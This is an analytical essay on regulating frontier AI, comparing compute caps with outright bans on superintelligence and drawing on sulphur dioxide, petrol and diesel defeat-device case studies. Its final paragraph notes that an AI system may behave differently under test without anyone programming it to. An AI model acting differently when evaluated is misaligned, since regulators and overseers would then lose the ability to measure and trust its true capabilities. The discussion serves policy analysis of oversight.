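# Outcome-based and input-based prohibitions: regulatory theory applied to frontier AI

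## Where a rule can apply: from inputs to outcomes

To prevent a harm, legislators can forbid the harmful result, whatever means produce it, or they can forbid or cap something used to produce it, such as a material, a machine or computing power. The first is an outcome-based prohibition and the second is an input-based prohibition. Governments have written both kinds for decades, against pollution, unsafe buildings and chemical weapons. Legislators now face the same choice with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Some campaigners and legislators want to outlaw superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary between bills and statements. Others want to limit the computing power that goes into AI systems, because they think nobody could build a superintelligence without a great deal of it.

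A legislature can regulate night driving by outcome, requiring that drivers be able to see in the dark, or by input, requiring that cars have lights. An American court compared the two rules in 1988, in *Wood v. General Motors*, and saw little difference between them. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, grants that lights may always be an acceptable way to comply, but suspects the court lacked imagination, since some later device may do the same job for less money. A carmaker under the lights rule would still have to fit lights, while one under the visibility rule could switch to the new device. The lights rule is easier to enforce, though, because a police officer can check a headlamp in a second, while checking what a driver can see requires some kind of test.

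The visibility rule is a performance standard, which sets a result and leaves the method to the regulated party. The lights rule is a design standard, which prescribes the technology or method. Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, trace performance standards to the Code of Hammurabi, which required builders to make the walls of a house solid. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, points out that a performance standard gives a firm no more freedom than a design standard when only one method can currently achieve the required result.

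A management-based rule requires a firm to analyse its own risks, plan against them and document what it does. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives the example of American meat plants. Government inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. Since 1996 the Department of Agriculture has required each plant to chart its process, find every point at which it can remove or reduce a hazard, set its own limit for that point, check the limit at a stated frequency and correct any breach. In Coglianese and Lazer's scheme, a design standard applies to what a firm does, a performance standard to the outcome, and a management-based rule to the planning that precedes both.

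### Means or ends, micro or macro

Coglianese sorts all such rules along two dimensions. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 National Academies report on regulating hazardous industries, sets them out; he sat on the committee that wrote it. A means-based rule commands or forbids an action, while an ends-based rule commands or forbids a result. A micro rule addresses one contributor to a problem, or one causal pathway towards it, while a macro rule addresses the whole problem that led the government to act. American car regulation contains both micro and macro rules. Hundreds of federal safety standards each cover one matter that has some bearing on crashes, such as lighting, braking or stability. For fuel economy, the agency that issues them sets an average for a maker's whole fleet, and the maker decides whether to change the engines, the weight or the mix of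 models.

An offshore oil platform can illustrate all four combinations.

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Fit a specified device that separates oil from water | Keep the oil concentration in discharged water below a limit |
| Macro | Analyse the platform's hazards and run a safety-management programme | Pay for the damage if oil spills |

The micro-means rule is the easiest to follow and to check, but it is the furthest removed from what people care about, the state of the sea. It also holds the operator to one device even after a better one appears. The micro-ends rule lets the operator choose, but it requires monitoring equipment that may be expensive or unreliable. Coglianese adds that it invites "teaching to the test". The macro-means rule suits risks that vary from platform to platform and outcomes that are hard to measure, but the regulator needs staff who can tell whether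 a plan is serious. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which Coglianese and Lazer describe, requires firms to write plans for using less of them but does not require firms to carry the plans out. The macro-ends rule targets the damage directly, but penalises it only after it has happened.

These are tendencies, and the evidence for them is thin. The committee found few systematic studies of how the designs compare in practice. Its own four case studies covered pipelines in the United States and Canada and offshore drilling in American waters and the North Sea, and regulators there used every type at once. The vocabulary is also misleading, because some officials call a rule "performance-based" when it only requires firms to run a management programme.

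A cap on the computing power used to make an AI system is clearly a micro-means rule. A ban on superintelligence is harder to classify. It is ends-based, since it forbids a result of research whatever the method. But opponents of superintelligence fear what such a system might do, or what people might do with it, rather than its existence in itself. On that view, superintelligence is a possible step towards catastrophe, and the ban is closer to a micro-ends rule, such as an emissions limit, than to a macro-ends rule, such as liability for a spill. Someone who thinks catastrophe would follow almost automatically will call the ban macro-ends. The difference matters because the weaker the link between building the system and catastrophe, the more the ban would stop harmless or useful work.

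### The ladder for AI

A law could apply at several points between the factory that makes a chip and the person an AI system injures. The rules in this table are illustrations.

| Stage | A rule at this stage | What an inspector must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No one may hold more than a set number of AI chips without a licence | Who has the chips, and where |
| Training compute | No one may train a model with more than a set number of operations | How many chips ran, for how long, and on what task |
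| Research activity | No one may direct AI systems to design more capable successors | What staff and software are working on |
| Tested capability | No one may keep a model that passes a given test | What the model can do when it performs at its best |
| Behaviour | No system in use may break into other people's computers | What the system did, and on whose instructions |
| Harm | The developer pays for the damage | How large the damage is, and what caused it |

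Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training requires arithmetic because developers repeatedly adjust a very large number of numerical settings, called parameters, as the model processes data. Multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds gives an estimate of training compute. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) use about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies, and several laws already contain one. Training compute excludes the arithmetic that a finished model performs when people use it, so a developer who improves a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question adds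 nothing to the total.

Training compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before the run begins, and because a large run needs buildings, electricity and hardware that are difficult to hide. It is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the law regulates in place of the harm it is concerned with. Coglianese and Lazer observe that a regulator can get a good projection of a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, without a detector. Chemistry fixes that relation, whereas the relation between compute and a model's ability changes as better training methods get more ability out of the same amount of compute.

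Research activity can matter as much as hardware, but it is hard to regulate because most of it consists of thinking, writing code and running small experiments on ordinary equipment. Testing the finished model measures the danger more directly. Regulators can set a capability threshold, a level of tested ability that triggers a duty, a safeguard or a halt, without a theory of how the developer got there. But such a test comes late for a ban on building something, because a positive result means that the forbidden thing already exists.

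In law, a precursor is a resource, ability or activity that is regulated because it brings a prohibited thing closer. Chips, compute and certain kinds of research are the obvious precursors of superintelligence. Some tested abilities may be precursors too, if a system that has them could help build the next one. Management-based rules don't belong to any single stage, because a law can require a developer to assess and document its risks at every stage.

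### Precise or vague, before or after

Whether a rule targets inputs or outcomes is separate from how precise it is, though people often assume that input rules are exact and outcome rules vague. At a workshop that Coglianese and Nash report, regulators discussed vegetation beside railway lines. A regulation can say that it must not "become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", or that it must stay at least three feet from the track. Both rules set an outcome, but only the second is precise. Rules about AI vary in the same way. A cap of 10²⁶ operations is a precise rule about inputs, while a ban on "unreasonably large" training runs would be a vague one. A ban on any model that scores above 90 per cent on a named test is a precise rule about outcomes, while a ban on "superintelligence", with no further definition, is a vague one.

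*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) provides the usual analysis of precision. By "standard", Kaplow means a loose legal command, not a performance standard. A rule's content is set in advance, while a standard's content is set afterwards by whoever judges the act. Rules therefore take more work to write, but standards are harder to follow, because each person has to guess how a judge will read them, and harder to apply, because the judge has to work out the answer case by case. People are also more likely to do what the law requires when they can easily find out what that is. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) separates the timing of a law's content from its detail, meaning how finely the law distinguishes one act from another. A speed limit, for example, is settled in advance but very simple.

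A precise rule is therefore most worthwhile when many people face the same decision, because the cost of drafting it is spread over all of them. Few organisations will ever be able to build a superintelligence, so drafting costs alone favour a vague rule. But courts decide what a vague rule requires only after someone has acted, and ruling in hindsight that a system was a superintelligence does little good if the system was as dangerous as lawmakers assumed.

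Rules also differ in whether they apply before harm occurs or only afterward. An ends-based rule can do either. An emissions limit is ends-based, and an inspector can enforce it before anyone falls ill. Liability applies only after an injury, though the prospect of it changes conduct earlier. The National Academies give the example of cleaners putting out signs on wet floors without an inspector having to demand it. In 1977 the economist Donald Wittman framed this choice as one between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. A traffic authority can monitor every driver's speed, or it can wait for crashes and charge the drivers who cause them. Which is better depends largely on the cost of monitoring.

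Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) identifies four factors that decide between liability and advance regulation: whether the private party or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for all the harm it might do, how likely it is that nobody will sue it, and what each system costs to administer. Two of these favour liability for frontier AI, because developers know far more about their models than any regulator does and courts cost little while nothing goes wrong. The other two favour regulation, because no company could pay for a catastrophe and victims may be unable to trace a diffuse harm to one model. Shavell concluded that the law ought to directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. The National Academies agree that liability cannot be the only control where the harm may be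 catastrophic, and add that firms may believe the accident will not happen to them.

A ban on an outcome can still apply before the outcome occurs. The law punishes attempted murder as well as murder, and a statute against superintelligence could likewise make it a crime to attempt to build one. For an attempt, English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to the offence, and the American Model Penal Code, on which many states have drawn, requires a substantial step towards it. Both also require intent, which an AI developer may lack. A company that trains a larger model in the hope of a better product, without knowing how capable it will be, is not attempting to build a superintelligence in the ordinary legal sense. A legislature could cover that case with an offence of recklessness. For either offence, prosecutors would need evidence of the steps taken, such as chip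 purchases, training runs and research plans. An outcome-based ban that works in advance therefore depends on much of the information that an input-based ban would collect.

### What it costs to regulate at each stage

Coglianese and Lazer argue that if governments could research, monitor and enforce rules for nothing, the choice of instrument would not matter, because any type could be made to work perfectly. Governments do face such costs, and so the aim is to reach a given objective with the least total cost to firms and the state. A simplified version of that idea, adapted to the choice of stage, has three terms:

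cost of a rule = (monitoring cost per actor × number of actors) + benefits lost to over-inclusion + expected harm from under-inclusion

Over-inclusion means that a rule catches harmless activity, and under-inclusion means that it misses harmful activity. Expected harm is the chance that a harmful system gets through despite the rule, multiplied by the damage it would do.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 20 companies train large models. Each year, checking training compute costs $4 million per company, and testing models costs $6 million per company. A liability rule has to cover the 1,000 firms that use AI, but it costs the courts only $50,000 a year per firm.

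| Rule applies to | Monitoring | Benefits lost | Chance of harm | Total if harm is 5,000 | Total if harm is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 80 | 100 | 2% | 280 | 2,180 |
| Tested capability | 120 | 20 | 2.5% | 265 | 2,640 |
| Harm (liability) | 50 | 0 | 6% | 350 | 6,050 |

With a harm of 5,000, the capability test is cheapest. It misses slightly more than the compute cap does, but it doesn't restrict large models that are harmless. If the harm were 1,000, liability would be cheapest, at 110, compared with 165 for the test and 200 for the cap.

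The last column shows an irreversible harm. A loss of 5,000 that people could have repaired within a year now recurs every year for ever. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, its present value is 5,000 ÷ 0.05, or 100,000. The compute cap is now cheapest, although its monitoring costs and waste have not changed. A large enough harm moves the best place for a rule towards the stage where the least harm gets through, almost regardless of the other costs.

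Irreversibility makes a harm larger and also makes it harder to regulate. After a series of repairable accidents, a regulator can correct a bad estimate of the chances, but a single permanent accident leaves no such opportunity. Liability also deters less, because a company that the accident would bankrupt or destroy has little reason to fear a damages claim. By contrast, a parliament can usually repeal a ban that turns out to be too broad, and this asymmetry is the best argument for acting early and on inputs.

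This reasoning has limits. Some of the benefits lost to a broad ban are also permanent, such as the lives of patients who die before a delayed medicine arrives. And once the harm is very large, the result depends almost entirely on the chances in the table, which nobody has measured in the real case. If we swap the 2 per cent and the 2.5 per cent, the capability test wins again, at 2,140 against 2,680. Irreversible harm therefore favours a cap on compute only if the cap would miss fewer dangerous systems than a test would, which depends on how closely compute tracks danger.

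### Four questions for any rule

The model does not specify where its numbers come from. Four questions help to fill them in, and they apply equally well to smokestacks and data centres.

Standards differ in how compliance can be verified. Coglianese and Nash separate standards that rest on measurement, such as a continuous monitor in a chimney, from standards that rest on prediction, such as a computer simulation of a nuclear plant. A ban on a kind of machine that nobody has yet built relies heavily on prediction. It also matters who can check compliance, how much checking costs, and whether the result comes before the harm.

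People can defeat a rule's purpose while following its letter, or appearing to. They can get around a limit on one input by substituting another or by splitting a large purchase into small ones. They can also prepare for a test, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test.

The type of rule affects innovation. Coglianese and Lazer note that requiring a particular technology removes a firm's reason to look for a better one. Performance standards leave firms free to search, although some, especially small ones, would rather have instructions than pay for the search. A prohibition is meant to stop one line of innovation, so the concern is how much other innovation it stops and where the remaining effort goes. A cap on training compute gives developers a reason to get more capability out of each operation, and so rewards research that makes the forbidden result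 possible on smaller computers.

Where a rule applies affects how well it holds up as technology changes. Regulators and researchers at a workshop described by Coglianese and Nash thought that performance standards can generally adapt to new technology and new hazards in a way that rules requiring specific technologies cannot. A limit set at a fixed number of operations stays exact, but developers can achieve more and more with that number, so legislators have to revise the limit or it will become a worse measure of danger. A word such as "superintelligence" needs no such revision, but courts and companies may come to read it differently as people get used to more capable machines.

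## Sulphur dioxide: a required technology compared with a limit on emissions

American coal-fired power stations offer unusually good evidence on how rules affect innovation, because within twenty years they faced three kinds of rule for the same pollutant. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which irritates the nose and throat and contributes to acid rain. A power station can emit less of it by using low-sulphur coal, by cleaning the coal before burning it, or by fitting a scrubber, which uses a material such as wet limestone to absorb sulphur dioxide from the exhaust gas.

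### Three rules for one pollutant

In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new power stations to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat from their fuel. The EPA based this performance standard on technology it considered adequately demonstrated, but stations didn't have to use that technology. Depending on its coal, a station had to remove between 0 and 85 per cent of its sulphur dioxide to meet the limit, according to *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005).

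In 1979 the EPA added a requirement that new stations remove 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide their coal would otherwise release, or 70 per cent if they emitted less than 0.6 pounds per million Btu. Coal cleaning removes less than 30 per cent, so the rule in effect required a scrubber. It was formally still a performance standard, but it left companies with little more freedom than a design standard would have.

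The percentage requirement could also treat stations with the same emissions differently. Suppose that one station burns coal that would release 8 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu and removes 90 per cent of it, while another burns coal that releases only 0.8 pounds and removes nothing. Both emit 0.8 pounds, and both meet the 1971 limit, but only the station burning the dirtier coal complies with the 1979 rule.

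The reason was partly political. Popp explains in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2001) that Congress wanted to protect miners in high-sulphur coal states, whose customers might otherwise have switched to cleaner coal. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in their 1980 article *Beyond the New Deal* that power stations could have satisfied the Clean Air Act by burning low-sulphur coal without scrubbers. Environmental groups challenged the rule as too lax and power companies challenged it as too strict, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981).

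Congress repealed the percentage requirement in 1990 and replaced it with a national cap. From 1995 the dirtiest stations needed an allowance for each ton they emitted, and from 2000 the scheme covered most of the others. The cap was then 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power stations had emitted in 1980. Stations could sell spare allowances to others that emitted more than their share. Companies could therefore switch to coal with less sulphur, fit scrubbers or buy allowances, whichever cost least. Popp cites an estimate that scrubbers achieved 45 per cent of the reductions in 1995 and fuel switching the other 55 per cent.

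An inspector can verify an emission limit with a monitor in the chimney, but companies tried to get round each of the earlier rules. Some built tall chimneys, which improved the air nearby by sending the gas elsewhere. Others cut emissions only when the weather would have trapped them. By 1972 almost all the states had drawn up plans that required continuous reductions instead. Power companies sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 1976. The 1979 rule had a bigger gap. It applied only to new and substantially modified stations, so companies could avoid it by keeping old ones running. The 1990 cap covered those old stations too.

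### Invention before and after the cap

Economists expected the cap to encourage more innovation than the earlier rules had, because a company could now sell the right to emit every extra ton it removed. Yet patents on sulphur dioxide control peaked before trading began. Popp tried to explain this by matching patents with data on 180 scrubbers that power stations had installed by 1997. He grouped the scrubbers by the rule that applied to them and by the share of sulphur dioxide each removed.

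| Federal rule | Scrubbers | Removed under 90% | Removed 90% | Removed over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (construction began before August 1971) | 33 | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| 1971 emission-rate limit | 80 | 44 | 23 | 13 |
| 1979 percentage rule | 41 | 16 | 18 | 7 |
| 1990 law (in service from 1990, outside the earlier rules) | 26 | 1 | 3 | 22 |

Under the 1979 rule, the largest group of scrubbers removed exactly the required 90 per cent of sulphur dioxide. Of the 16 that removed less, 14 were at stations whose emissions were low enough to qualify for the 70 per cent requirement. After 1990, 19 of the 26 new scrubbers removed at least 95 per cent.

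To find out whether inventions caused the improvement, Popp estimated the stock of useful knowledge in each year *t*:

K_t = Σ e^(−β₁s) × (1 − e^(−β₂(s+1))) × PAT_(t−s), summed over s = 0, 1, 2, …

PAT_(t−s) is the number of relevant patents granted *s* years earlier. The first factor lowers a patent's weight as it becomes obsolete at rate β₁, and the second raises it as the knowledge spreads at rate β₂. With Popp's main values, β₁ = 0.1 and β₂ = 0.25, a patent counts most four years after its grant. He then tested whether stations installed more effective scrubbers when the stock was larger, allowing for coal prices and regulations, and whether patents from 1990 onwards had an extra effect.

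A typical year's patents from before the cap raised the share of sulphur dioxide that a new scrubber removed by only 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points, while a year's patents from after it raised the share by 1.58 points. The number of patents hardly changed, at 71 a year between 1979 and 1991 and 66 a year afterwards. Patents from both periods made scrubbers cheaper to run. A scrubber cost about $3 million a year to run, and the average patent from before 1990 saved a station about $4,100 a year, compared with about $6,400 for one from the 1990s. Popp also considered whether the older inventions were slow to spread, but even when he assumed that a patent had its greatest effect after 17 years, the older ones barely improved removal.

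Taylor and colleagues think more highly of the earlier rules. In their longest series, inventors filed no more than four relevant American patents in any year before 1970, although the federal government had paid for research since 1955. After 1970 the number never fell below 76. Laws and expected laws accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in that series, compared with 4 per cent for public research spending. Patents also peaked in 1988, when Congress had been debating a new law but had not passed one. The experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed thought inventors were anticipating that law.

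Scrubbers also improved through practical experience. Early ones clogged so badly that workers sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. Each time the total amount of electricity generated with wet limestone scrubbers doubled, their operating costs fell by 17 per cent. The cost of building a standard scrubber halved in twenty years. Most of these gains came before the cap, and by 1989 the best wet scrubbers removed 95 per cent of the sulphur dioxide.

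Each rule change also ended some lines of research. Patents on coal cleaning grew quickly in the early 1970s and collapsed after 1979, when cleaning alone could no longer satisfy the law. Research on dry scrubbers, which cost less than wet ones but remove less sulphur dioxide, suffered similarly after the 1990 cap, because companies preferred to burn low-sulphur coal at many stations and fit highly effective wet scrubbers at a few.

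Both studies show that innovation can continue under prescriptive rules. Companies that had to buy scrubbers wanted cheaper ones, and suppliers invented them. But the 1979 rule removed the reason to buy a scrubber that did more than the law required.

It is less clear whether the cap caused better inventions. Scrubbers that removed 95 per cent of sulphur dioxide existed by 1989, so the cap may have changed what power stations bought more than what inventors could offer. Popp's measure of 1990s patents is zero before 1990 and builds up afterwards, so he could have attributed other improvements from the same years to those patents. He also had only 26 scrubbers from the new regime, and companies had chosen to install them where high removal paid best.

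Taylor and colleagues cannot show that a cap is worse for innovation, because nobody can tell from this history what a cap would have done in 1971. They acknowledge that supporters of caps can argue that this one came too late, after scrubbers had matured. Scrubber patents also don't cover improvements in mining, transporting or burning low-sulphur coal, which became much cheaper after the government deregulated the railways.

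### Petrol: a flexible rule that achieved little

American petrol rules show that flexible rules do not always work better. Ground-level ozone, which damages the lungs, forms when volatile organic compounds (VOCs), including those in petrol vapour, react with nitrogen oxides. From 1989, federal rules limited the total VOCs that could evaporate from petrol and let refiners decide which to remove. In 1996, California introduced a stricter rule that also limited the particular compounds most likely to form ozone.

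In *Clearing the Air?*, Auffhammer and Kellogg (2011) compared ozone levels just before and after each rule took effect, and between places with and without the rule. Petrol rules suit this method because every car in an area starts burning the new fuel at about the same time. The federal rules had no measurable effect on average. California's rule cut ozone by 16 per cent in the Los Angeles–San Diego area, where the air was worst, but had less effect elsewhere in the state. The federal standard cost 1 to 1.5 cents a gallon and California's cost 8 to 11 cents, according to their summary in the magazine Resources, *Improving Air Quality by Reformulating Gasoline*. By their rough estimate, the lives saved were enough to justify California's rule.

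Refiners had met the federal limit by removing butane, which is cheap to take out but forms little ozone. Some VOCs are almost 80 times as reactive as others. For example, if petrol gives off 90 grams of a mild compound with an ozone score of 1 per gram, and 10 grams of a reactive one with a score of 20 per gram, the total score is 90 + 200, or 290. A refiner who must cut VOCs by 10 grams can legally remove 10 grams of the mild compound, which lowers the score by 3 per cent, or all of the reactive one, which lowers it by 69 per cent, and will choose whichever is cheaper.

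Aldy and Auffhammer (2023) re-examined the petrol rules in *Localizing Environmental Regulation* and found that California's still brought large improvements, while the benefits of the others were small or statistically insignificant. The federal approach may therefore have done a little good, but much less than California's.

### When flexibility helps

A flexible rule encourages a firm to find the cheapest way to change what the law measures. This works well if that measure tracks the harm. The total weight of volatile organic compounds (VOCs) was a poor guide to ozone, and California did better by regulating the compounds that contributed most to it. A flexible limit that weighted each compound by its tendency to form ozone might also have worked.

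Tons of sulphur dioxide are a better but imperfect proxy for harm, because a ton does more damage near a city than in an empty region. Resources reports a similar problem in another large trading scheme, where the economist Meredith Fowlie found that companies had concentrated their cuts in places where pollution did relatively little damage.

Firms also need a lawful way to reach the goal. Power companies had several under the cap and still had one under the 1979 rule. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (ITIF, 2018) discusses 12 conditions that influence how firms respond to regulation and concludes that the research yields no simple prescriptions for policymakers.

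How often regulators should tighten a standard is unsettled. Popp notes that if regulators demand more whenever technology improves, firms may have a reason not to improve it, though he does not test this. Taylor and colleagues recommend revisiting standards about every five years, because inventors keep working when they expect stricter ones. Both effects are plausible, because a stricter standard hurts power companies but benefits companies that sell scrubbers.

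### When the rule forbids the goal itself

In all these cases the government objected to a by-product. Companies could go on selling electricity and petrol, so an invention that reduced the pollution was worth money. A ban on superintelligence forbids the product itself, so a developer has no equivalent of the scrubber that would make the product legal to sell.

Such a ban would still leave much innovation lawful. Developers could sell specialised systems that fall well short of superintelligence to the many customers who want a particular job done. But if more capable systems earn more, developers will also build as close to the legal limit as they can, much as power companies bought scrubbers that removed exactly 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide. If the law measures the wrong thing, developers could comply while the danger grows. A cap on training compute leaves the goal of building superintelligence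 lawful, so it gives developers a reason to train more efficiently.

A legislature could create a lawful route to building a superintelligence by making the ban a moratorium that would end once developers showed they could control one. Research on control would then have commercial value, as scrubbers did once the law required them. The patent record suggests this could be a much stronger incentive than research grants alone.

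The comparison is weak in one important respect. The EPA was demanding wider use and improvement of scrubbers, which power stations in London had used since 1926, but nobody has demonstrated a way to control a superintelligence. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) lists as one risk of performance standards that agencies may set targets no existing technology can meet. If researchers never found a method of control, the moratorium would become a permanent ban. If regulators accepted weak evidence of control to avoid that, developers would have the same reason as the refiners to do whatever was the cheapest way to pass.

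## Vehicle emissions tests, and why they are a poor model for banning superintelligence

Governments regulate vehicle exhaust by setting a limit, testing each type of vehicle against it, and banning the sale of any type that fails. A legislature could outlaw AI above a certain level of ability in the same way. Coglianese calls an emissions limit the paradigm of a performance standard in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review). American presidents have told agencies since the early 1990s to prefer such standards wherever feasible, as Bennear and Coglianese note in *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review). But the approach has failed in two well-documented cases involving diesel engines.

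### Limit, test and certificate

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help to form ozone. The American Tier 2 rules, which covered the Volkswagen cars discussed below, let a manufacturer choose among several sets of limits for each model. Its fleet still had to average no more than 0.07 grams of NOx a mile, according to DieselNet's guide to American standards, *USA*.

Emissions per mile depend on how someone drives, so regulators also have to standardise the driving. A technician puts the car on rollers in a laboratory and follows a set pattern of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The Code of Federal Regulations (2002) sets out the city driving schedule second by second, up to second 1,372. A fixed schedule makes the test repeatable and the results comparable between cars, but it also means that every manufacturer knows exactly what the test will be.

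A manufacturer that passes receives a certificate of conformity, which it needs to sell the vehicle. *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017) explains that manufacturers must also test cars already in owners' hands and report defects and warranty claims. The EPA and California's air agency run their own tests and can order recalls. By 2017 the maximum civil penalty was $45,268 per vehicle, so selling 100,000 illegal cars could cost a company about $4.5 billion.

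### Truck engines in the 1990s

By the 1990s, computers controlled fuel injection in heavy truck engines. Injecting the fuel slightly earlier saves fuel but makes it burn hotter, which produces more NOx. The official test simulated only city driving, with its constant changes of speed, so a computer could take a long spell at a steady speed as a sign of highway driving and switch to the earlier timing. The EPA estimated that this improved fuel economy by 4 to 8 per cent (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak 2004, *Regulating by Litigation*).

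In 1998 the US government reached a settlement with seven manufacturers that made over 95 per cent of the country's heavy diesel engines. According to EPA's *Caterpillar, Inc. Diesel Engines Settlement*, they had sold 1.3 million engines that turned off emission controls during highway driving and emitted up to three times the NOx level of the time. In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash put the excess NOx emissions at more than a million tons. They cite an estimate that this equalled the emissions of 65 million extra cars a year, and say it may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

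The manufacturers denied breaking the law. They argued that the numerical limits applied only under test conditions, and that outside those conditions they had to obey only the ban on defeat devices, which bypass or disable a required emission control. Morriss and colleagues have some sympathy with this. They quote a 1972 EPA memo, according to which even an ordinary carburettor adjusts to driving conditions, so it is hard to separate the engine from its control system. A computer may also change an engine's settings for a good reason, such as protecting the engine from damage. In 1997 a senior official at California's air agency said he wished the manufacturers had minimised emissions however the engines ran, "but they weren't required to do that".

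Caterpillar, one of the seven, helped fund the work of Morriss and colleagues, which is a reason for caution about their conclusions. But much of their evidence comes from the EPA's own papers and a congressional staff report, and it suggests that the agency had plenty of warning. In June 1991 Mercedes-Benz showed EPA officials data on a competitor's engine whose timing changed after it had run longer than the test. A month later a programmer told the agency that another manufacturer had hired him to write defeat-device code. EPA officials maintained that they discovered the problem only in 1997, when they retested an engine that had failed.

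Coglianese and Nash (2017), in *The Law of the Test*, attribute the problem to the same flexibility that makes performance standards attractive. Letting engineers find cheaper ways to cut pollution also lets them find cheaper ways to pass the test without cutting pollution as intended. A rule fixing the injection timing at every speed would have left less room for this, but it would have had the usual drawbacks of a design standard.

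### Volkswagen, 2009 to 2015

After the settlement, the truck-engine makers hired West Virginia University to propose a mobile system for measuring emissions on the road. EPA's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From 2004 and Later Model Year* (2000) added test procedures covering a broad range of engine conditions, starting with the 2007 model year. The California Air Resources Board expected such supplementary tests to end the use of defeat devices in truck engines.

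From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed this after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, asked them to measure emissions from three diesel cars on Californian roads. The award for the project was about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

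For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted the cars with portable analysers and drove them over five routes, including highways, city streets and a mountain road. California's regulators also tested two of the cars on rollers in their laboratory. The limit of 0.07 grams a mile is about 0.043 grams a kilometre.

| Car | NOx in the laboratory (grams per km) | NOx on the road |
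|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain route |

Cars A and B were the Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). A high reading on the road does not prove cheating, because hills alone can raise emissions, as car C shows. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres but stayed under it on some flat stretches in cruise control. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they had driven, and California's regulators had to do further tests before anyone could establish the cause of the high emissions.

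In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting about 482,000 cars with software to cheat emissions tests, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Cars with larger engines later brought the total to about 590,000. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the smaller engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx and the larger ones up to nine times. Volkswagen accepted a $14.7 billion settlement, a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil payments. In 2017 and 2018 regulators approved modifications that reduced emissions from many of the cars.

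Road and laboratory results can still differ widely. Johnson, Scora and colleagues used on-board sensors to estimate the emissions of 72 diesel trucks with a newer kind of NOx control, and found that 12 emitted more than three times the standard.

### What the model takes for granted

Coglianese (2017) argues in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that performance standards work badly when officials cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. Vehicle regulation is a favourable case for such standards, but manufacturers still evaded it for years. It has five advantages that a ban on superintelligence may lack.

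| The model assumes that | With vehicles |
|---|---|
| People agree on a single measure | The limit is in grams per mile |
| Inspectors can measure repeatedly | Thousands of near-identical cars are on public roads |
| Harm accumulates, so a late discovery still helps | Each mile adds a little more pollution |
| Firms know how to comply | Engineers can measure and adjust emissions before sale |
| The state can punish offenders afterwards | Companies and courts outlast the offence |

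Vehicle emissions tests measure pollutants in grams, but general ability has no comparable unit. Suppose one AI system far outperforms human experts on 60 tasks out of 100 and does worse on the other 40, while a second slightly outperforms them on all 100. The first may have the higher average score, but the second beats the experts on more tasks. A ban has to specify which system is closer to superintelligence, and the usual definitions, including the one that accompanied the 2025 public statement calling for a ban, leave this open to dispute.

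A regulator could settle the matter by decreeing a fixed list of tasks and a weight for each. Vehicle tests contain arbitrary choices too, and Morriss and colleagues note that engines tuned to the American test did poorly on the European one, and vice versa. But inspectors using a badly chosen driving schedule still measure the right gas, whereas a bad choice of tasks could leave them measuring something that has little to do with the danger. Coglianese's example of a narrow measure is the early American airbag standard, which relied on dummies the size of an average man. Airbags that met it put children and smaller adults at greater risk.

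Emissions regulators can test cars repeatedly. If one check has a 30 per cent chance of exposing an illegal car, ten independent checks have a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A regulator who gets only one check before a catastrophe has only the 30 per cent chance. The checks must also differ from one another, because Volkswagen's cars could have passed the same laboratory cycle a thousand times without anyone learning what they emitted on the road.

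The West Virginia researchers needed only three cars and a modest budget because Volkswagen's cars were already on sale to the public. Outsiders cannot test an AI model that exists only on its developer's computers. An AI system may also behave differently under test without anyone programming it to, whereas someone at Volkswagen had to write software to detect the test.

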